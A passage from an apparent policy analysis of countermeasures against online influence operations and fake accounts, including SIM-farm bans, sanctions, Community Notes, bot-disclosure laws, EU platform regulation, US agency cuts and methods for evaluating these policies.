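Platforms can make it harder to register accounts in bulk. As part of the Riga experiment, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues built software that tried to open accounts automatically. Facebook and Bluesky suspended these accounts immediately. X and Instagram usually required a CAPTCHA, which the team could pay an outside service to solve. TikTok and YouTube didn't require one. Other factors evidently affect the price of fake accounts too, perhaps including how many old accounts sellers have in stock. Accounts cost about 7 euro cents each on TikTok and YouTube, but only roughly 1 cent on Instagram and X, despite the CAPTCHAs.

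Identity checks would be a bigger obstacle, but they would exclude people without documents and endanger dissidents who post under invented names. A platform could limit this harm by checking only advertisers, which would still address the method that let the Riga team reach many people cheaply. The team left VKontakte out of its advertising test because the site requires a complex, government-run identity check.

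Another approach is to restrict the supply of phone numbers. A SIM farm is a device that holds many SIM cards, so one person can receive the verification codes for many accounts. The UK government's *Government Response to the Consultation "Preventing the use of SIM farms"* defined it as a device that can make calls, send texts and hold more than four SIM cards at once. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026, banned people in the UK from owning or supplying one without a legitimate reason. Offenders face an unlimited fine in England and Wales, or a fine of up to £5,000 in Scotland and Northern Ireland.

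The UK government planned to start the SIM-farm ban at the end of October 2026, six months after the Act passed. The Home Office published guidance for the police in July, but that month the law firm DWF still listed the SIM-farm measures as not yet in force. Even if the ban started on time, it had only about five weeks to affect prices before early December.

The ban is aimed at scam texts rather than political manipulation. RPC's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025), a review by the committee that checks the British government's impact assessments, rated the plans for monitoring and evaluating the bill's measures "very weak". The government planned to count the scam texts that phone companies blocked, but acknowledged it would be hard to attribute any fall to the ban. The committee also asked for better evidence on costs to legitimate users. Exempting small businesses would reduce those costs,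 but the government rejected an exemption because fraudsters could set up small companies to qualify.

Price differences between countries suggest that rules on SIM cards can affect the cost of verifying accounts. At the average prices in the Cambridge index, 10,000 verifications would cost about $1,000 in Britain and $49,300 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo identification. A government could easily afford either amount, but a business that sells fake likes in small orders might not be able to.

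An operator can avoid one country's rules by buying phone numbers from another. The University of Cambridge reports that sellers stopped offering Russian numbers by September 2025, after Russia banned people from registering accounts for others. Sellers based in Russia still offered foreign numbers. A British ban may therefore do little on Facebook, but it could do more on WhatsApp and Telegram, where users can see that a number is foreign.

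### Sanctions and payments

Sanctions freeze an operator's assets and stop companies from doing business with them. The EU sanctioned two Russian companies, Social Design Agency and Structura, in 2023, and the United States did the same in 2024. Both accuse the companies of running Doppelganger. In 2026, Doppelganger was still the most persistent Russian operation that Meta tracked. In December 2025, the EU also sanctioned John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer living in Moscow, whom it accuses of supporting Storm-1516. Storm-1516 continued throughout 2026.

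Operators in Moscow may have few foreign assets to lose to sanctions, but their Western partners can be prosecuted. *Written evidence submitted by Nina Jankowicz, CEO, The American Sunlight Project* describes an American case from 2024. Prosecutors alleged that the Russian broadcaster RT had channelled about $10 million to conservative YouTube influencers through a company called Tenet Media, which closed soon after the indictment. The case is better evidence for targeting intermediaries than for sanctioning people who never leave Russia, although RT may have found another way to pay influencers.

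Authorities could also try to cut off payments to sellers of fake engagement. Latvian investigators traced four of the ten payments in the Riga experiment to accounts at Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange. The other six passed through services that pool customers' money, so investigators would need those services' help to trace them further.

One of the four sellers was apparently Russian, and EU sanctions forbid companies under EU jurisdiction from providing cryptocurrency wallets to Russian residents. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues therefore suggest that serving this seller may have breached the sanctions. To prove a breach, investigators would have to establish who owned the account and which Binance company provided it.

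Evidence from email spam suggests that cutting off payments can work. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko et al., 2011) found that a handful of banks handled payments for 95 per cent of the spam-advertised medicines, software and imitation luxury goods it studied. *Priceless* (McCoy et al., 2012) showed that complaints to card networks could get sellers' bank accounts closed and seriously damage their businesses. Cryptocurrency makes this harder because a seller can create a new address in seconds. But exchanges usually require identity documents to open an account, and sellers who avoid exchanges have more trouble turning the money into cash.

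### Removing and demoting posts

Removing a network stops its accounts from reaching anyone else, but operators can buy replacements. In *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues measured how quickly the market for such accounts recovers. They helped Twitter disable several million accounts registered by 27 sellers, then ordered more. About 90 per cent of the new accounts were already suspended when they arrived. Among accounts bought two weeks later, the share was 54 per cent.

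Removing accounts probably disrupts an influence operation more when the accounts have real followers, because they can take months to replace. A count of removed accounts doesn't distinguish these from empty profiles or show whether the accounts' fake engagement stayed up, as most of it did in the Riga experiment.

Platforms can also demote a post, which means showing it lower in people's feeds without deleting it. This does less harm than removal when the platform has wrongly suspected a real person. However, people often can't tell that a platform has demoted their posts, so they can't appeal. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to tell users about such restrictions and give reasons. Outsiders have little evidence on how much demotion reduces the reach of influence operations, because only the platform knows what its feeds would otherwise have shown.

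### Community Notes

Community Notes lets users add corrections or context to misleading posts. Twitter introduced it as Birdwatch in 2021, and Meta adopted a version in the United States in 2025. Other users rate each proposed note, and X shows the note publicly only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Its basic formula predicts each rating as follows:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

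Suppose the overall average rating is 0.5 and all raters are equally generous, half with a viewpoint of +1 and half with −1. If the +1 raters all rate a note as helpful (1) and the −1 raters all rate it as unhelpful (0), the formula attributes the split to viewpoint, giving the note a viewpoint of 0.5 and a helpfulness of 0. If 95 per cent of each group rate another note as helpful, it gets a viewpoint of 0 and a helpfulness of 0.45. The threshold in X's published code is about 0.40, so users would see only the second note. The real calculation has further adjustments, but this treatment of viewpoint is why one party's supporters can't publish a note just by voting for it in large numbers.

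Community Notes is better studied than most other policies. In Twitter's early randomised tests, people who saw a note were 15 to 35 per cent less likely to like or share the post. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) compared posts that received notes with similar posts that didn't. Notes reduced later reposts by an average of 46 per cent but total reposts by only 12 per cent, which suggests that about three quarters of the reposts happened before the note appeared.

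Coverage is also limited. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found in 2025 that more than 90 per cent of proposed notes had never been shown to the public. Some of those notes were wrong or unnecessary, so this doesn't mean that 90 per cent of false posts escaped correction. But a rule that requires agreement between opponents will tend to keep accurate notes on the most divisive subjects from being shown.

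X has let AI programs draft notes since 2025, though people still rate them. AI drafting might make the system faster, which could matter against an operation like Storm-1516. Its fake videos about the Texas Senate candidate spread among bots for about 12 hours before accounts with large followings shared one. A note during those hours might have discouraged some of the later sharing. Notes are much less useful against fake accounts that express ordinary opinions, because there may be no false claim to correct.

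### Showing where an account is based

In November 2025, X began showing the country or region where an account appears to be based. Users quickly found that some popular accounts posing as American Trump supporters were apparently run from other countries. The feature can expose simple deceptions without anyone removing posts.

An operator can hide its location from X's account labels with a VPN, and the University of Cambridge notes that many sellers of fake accounts offer ways around such labels. The labels can also be wrong about real people who travel or use a VPN for privacy. Even a correct label doesn't prove deception, since an American can comment on American politics from Nigeria. A label is most useful when the account holder has claimed to live somewhere else. X could test whether people trust or share an account less after seeing its location. The early cases show only that labels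 can identify some impostors.

### Making bots identify themselves

California's bot law, which took effect in July 2019, makes it illegal to use a bot to mislead Californians in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It applies only to accounts that are wholly or almost wholly automated, on sites with at least 10 million monthly American visitors. Operators break the law only if they intend to deceive people about both the bot's artificial identity and the content of its message, and they can avoid liability by clearly disclosing that the account is a bot.

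These conditions protect harmless automation and reduce the risk that the law will restrict ordinary speech, but they also exclude most of the influence operations that matter. A troll farm employee isn't a bot, and an account run partly by software and partly by a person may not qualify as one either. The law doesn't require platforms to look for violators, and an operator in Russia has little reason to fear prosecution in California. The law is more useful against an American campaign or contractor, which can be identified and fined.

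Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required developers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them to disclose that they are AI, unless this is obvious. A separate rule requires disclosure of AI-generated text published to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This exception is reasonable for newspapers, but an influence operation with a fake editor could try to claim it. An operator can also use an open-weight model and leave out the notice.

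Labelling a message as AI-written doesn't necessarily make it less persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written policy arguments with different labels. The labels changed who people thought had written a message but didn't significantly change how persuasive it was. People may judge an argument by its content, in which case a label protects their right to know without making them harder to influence. Labels might do more against bots posing as a local majority, because readers would learn that the supposed neighbours don't exist.

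Labels on honest bots may also make people more confident that unlabelled accounts are human. Proof-of-personhood schemes try to avoid this by having people prove that they are real. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which a government or other trusted organisation checks each person once and issues a digital credential. The person's phone can then prove to a website that it holds a valid credential without revealing the person's name. The phone gives each site a different code, which stays the same on that site. The site can therefore recognise a second account from the same person, but two sites can't compare codes to track someone.

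Under a strict limit of one account per person, a contractor who wanted 500 accounts posing as local residents would need 500 real people's credentials. Some people would probably rent theirs out, and the limit wouldn't stop influencers from taking secret payments, but it would still make large networks much more expensive.

The main drawbacks of requiring users to prove they are unique people are reduced privacy and access. Someone has to do the initial check, and people who fail or refuse it could lose their accounts. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, scans people's irises to make sure they register only once. Regulators in Kenya and Spain have ordered it to stop collecting this data. Unlike a password, an iris can't be replaced if the data leaks. Issuing credentials through several organisations would reduce dependence on any one of them, but a person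 could then obtain several credentials and open several accounts. Most schemes are still voluntary, so there is little evidence of how they would affect influence operations on a major platform.

### European supervision of platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act sets stricter rules for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess each year whether their services create serious risks, including risks to elections from fake accounts. They must also take reasonable steps to reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. The European Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide annual revenue.

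Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues point out that fake engagement is still easy to buy despite the Act. The Act may have contributed to the rise in account removals in 2025, but VKontakte, which is not on the Commission's list of very large platforms, removed the largest share. Supervisors shouldn't rely too heavily on how a platform handles individual complaints, because TikTok removed fake engagement from posts that the Riga team reported to it directly, while similar activity remained on posts they hadn't reported.

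In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. It found that X's blue checkmark misled users because anyone could pay for one without a meaningful identity check. It also found that X's public ad archive was inadequate and that the company obstructed researchers' access to public data. X has challenged the decision in court. The checkmark finding is relevant to fake accounts, but none of the three findings shows how many Europeans any influence operation reached.

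The Commission opened its election case against TikTok in December 2024, after Romania annulled its presidential vote. The case concerns whether TikTok properly assessed and limited the risks from its recommendation system, coordinated manipulation and political advertising, so the Commission can find against TikTok without proving that fake accounts won Georgescu any votes. A year after the vote, the Commission still hadn't reached a decision. Any decision will come too late for the 2024 election, but it could change how platforms prepare for later ones.

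Critics in the United States call the Act a tool for censorship. Platforms facing large fines may remove lawful posts to be safe, and the Commission, which enforces the rules, is a political body. Supporters reply that the Act doesn't make false statements illegal and that users can appeal against removals. Courts can also review the Commission's decisions. These protections are a sufficient reply to the claim that the law bans opinions, but platforms may still remove lawful posts out of caution, and how often they do so would have to be measured. In December 2025 the US State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the Act, and four campaigners from entering the country.

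### Researchers' access to data

The Act could restore some of the data that researchers have lost. They no longer have free access to Twitter data, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts. Meta's replacement, the Content Library, has stricter eligibility rules. The platforms' own reports are an incomplete substitute. According to Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, X published no enforcement updates during their experiment, and Meta gave removal figures for Facebook but not for Instagram.

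Since 29 October 2025, researchers have been able to apply under the EU's Digital Services Act for data that platforms don't make public. A national regulator checks that they are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and are studying a serious risk in the EU. If the regulator approves the request, the platform must provide the data, although the platform can ask for changes to protect trade secrets or users' security.

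The data-access procedure could be the Act's most valuable contribution to the subject. A researcher could ask how many real accounts in one country saw a network's posts, which public view counters can't show. But the procedure covers research on risks in the EU, so it may be little help to someone studying an American election. Access is also useful only if the platform has kept its logs of which posts it showed to whom. Once it deletes them, nobody can reconstruct an operation's reach.

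### The United States closes its foreign-influence units

The second Trump administration has undone much of the system that American agencies built after 2016. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, lost its legal authority in December 2024, and the administration closed its successor in April 2025. It had already disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. In August 2025 it announced plans to dismantle most of the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which coordinated the intelligence agencies' work on foreign influence.

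The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) remains open but does much less for elections. ABC News' *40 days to midterms, election officials say new US cyber plan comes* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that the administration cut about 1,000 of the agency's employees and took $10 million from two cybersecurity programmes, one of which helped state and local election officials.

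The administration says that these units had become part of a system for censoring Americans. In the strongest version of this argument, a company that depends on the government for favourable regulation may treat a polite tip as an instruction, so officials don't need to order it to remove a post. Work that began with foreign accounts also expanded to cover false claims by Americans, whose speech the Constitution protects. Many critics rely on the Twitter Files, a series of articles based on internal company messages that Musk gave to selected journalists after buying Twitter.

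Much of the dispute concerns the Election Integrity Partnership, a research project that tracked false claims about voting in 2020. Some critics said it had censored 22 million tweets. Jankowicz replies that this was the number of tweets the project studied. The project identified 2,890 of them, about 0.013 per cent, as probable violations of Twitter's rules, and Twitter took no action on nearly two thirds of those. DiResta, who helped run the project, says that the State Department sent it only 15 tips, that 13 of them mentioned foreign state media, and that the researchers thought only nine were worth sending to a platform.

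Both women are defending their own work. Jankowicz briefly led the Disinformation Governance Board, a Homeland Security body that critics called a "Ministry of Truth". She says it had no operational authority, no budget and no full-time staff except her. The Partnership started in 2020 and the board in 2022, so one critic's claim that the Partnership was created to replace the board cannot be true.

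These figures refute the claim that researchers had 22 million tweets removed. They also make coercion less likely in this case, because a company that felt compelled to obey would presumably have acted on more than about a third of the flagged tweets. But they don't rule out that officials improperly pressured platforms. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit over such pressure because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government had caused their alleged harm, so it didn't decide whether officials had broken the law.

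The censorship argument supports some restrictions on how agencies contact platforms. A government could publish every tip after a delay or forbid officials to flag Americans' posts. The argument is a much weaker reason to stop tracking foreign operations or warning election officials about them, since neither activity requires anyone to remove a post.

### What election officials lost

State officials say the cuts have affected them. According to ABC News, Maine's secretary of state, Shenna Bellows, described communication with CISA as "sporadic and irregular" and said restoring intelligence briefings on foreign threats would help. Minnesota expected to pay private companies about $250,000 to test its systems for weaknesses. CISA published an election security plan on 24 September, 40 days before the vote, but it named no specific threats from Russia, China or Iran in 2026.

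Bellows and Minnesota's secretary of state are Democrats. Kris Warner, West Virginia's Republican secretary of state, acknowledged the cuts but said CISA was still checking his state's public websites for free. His office had also hired one of the agency's departing election advisers. Johnson (2026) reported in July, in *States are building their own election defense networks as federal support evaporates*, that some officials distrusted federal directives but feared a criminal investigation if they didn't follow them.

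Complaints continued in October. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump admin's retreat from foreign-influence fight is weakening US defenses, sources say*, reported that states and companies were getting less federal help. CNN interviewed nearly a dozen election security experts just before the vote and concluded that federal channels for warning election officials were at their weakest since 2016 (quoted in Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats*, 2026). Intelligence agencies were still tracking foreign operations but had more difficulty passing on what they knew.

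This is good evidence of lost capacity, but it doesn't show that more voters saw foreign propaganda. Much of the lost help concerned hacking and the physical safety of polling places. The agencies had never published an estimate of how many voters foreign propaganda reached, so there is no baseline for judging whether the cuts made a difference.

The EU has expanded its efforts against influence operations while the United States has cut back. In November 2025 the Commission presented the European Democracy Shield, a programme that includes a new centre for sharing warnings between member states, support for fact-checkers, and a plan for responding to major online incidents. Jankowicz urged Britain to work with the programme to replace some of the research funding lost in the United States. Much of the programme relies on voluntary cooperation, so its results will depend on how much national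 governments contribute. Neither the EU's approach nor that of the United States has yet been shown to change how many people influence operations reach.

### How to test a policy

Apart from Community Notes, most of these policies have been judged by easily counted results, such as removed accounts and fines. A better test would be to choose an outcome in advance and compare it with what would have happened without the policy.

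The British SIM-farm ban is a good candidate because the Cambridge index records prices every day in 197 countries. Suppose that the price of a WhatsApp verification with a British number rises from $1.00 to $1.60 after the ban, while the average price in 40 similar countries rises from $1.00 to $1.20. The estimated effect is the difference between the two rises:

effect = (1.60 − 1.00) − (1.20 − 1.00) = $0.40

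This assumes that, without the ban, British prices would have moved as they did in the other countries. To check whether the difference could be chance, a researcher can count how many of the 40 countries had a rise as large as Britain's without a ban. Even a clear result would show only the ban's effect on the price of an account. The platforms would have to provide data on how many fake accounts used British numbers before and after the ban, and how many real people saw those accounts' posts.

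Removal is harder to test because leaving a known network online to study it could harm people. But platforms rarely have enough staff to investigate every suspected network at once. If 60 networks are waiting and investigators can handle 30 in a month, the platform could choose the 30 at random. At the end of the month, it could compare how many views from real people those 30 received with how many the other 30 did, without deliberately delaying any investigation.

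A few networks usually get most of the views, so one very successful network could decide the result. The platform could reduce this problem by pairing networks with similar past audiences and randomly choosing which of each pair to investigate first. Researchers would also have to look for the same operators on other platforms, since a policy that only moves an audience from X to Telegram doesn't reduce the operation's reach.

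Measuring the effect on opinions would take much larger samples. With the simple comparison used earlier, detecting a one-point shift takes about 39,200 people in each group, all of them people the operation could reach. Most policies will therefore have to be judged mainly on reach. Reach is still a useful measure if results are given as numbers of people as well as percentages, because halving an audience of 200 protects very few voters.

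A fair test would also measure the harm to real users. This means checking a random sample of removed accounts to see how many belonged to real people, and counting the people who gave up on or failed identity checks. Outside researchers should do this, because a platform or government has an interest in reporting that its own policy worked.
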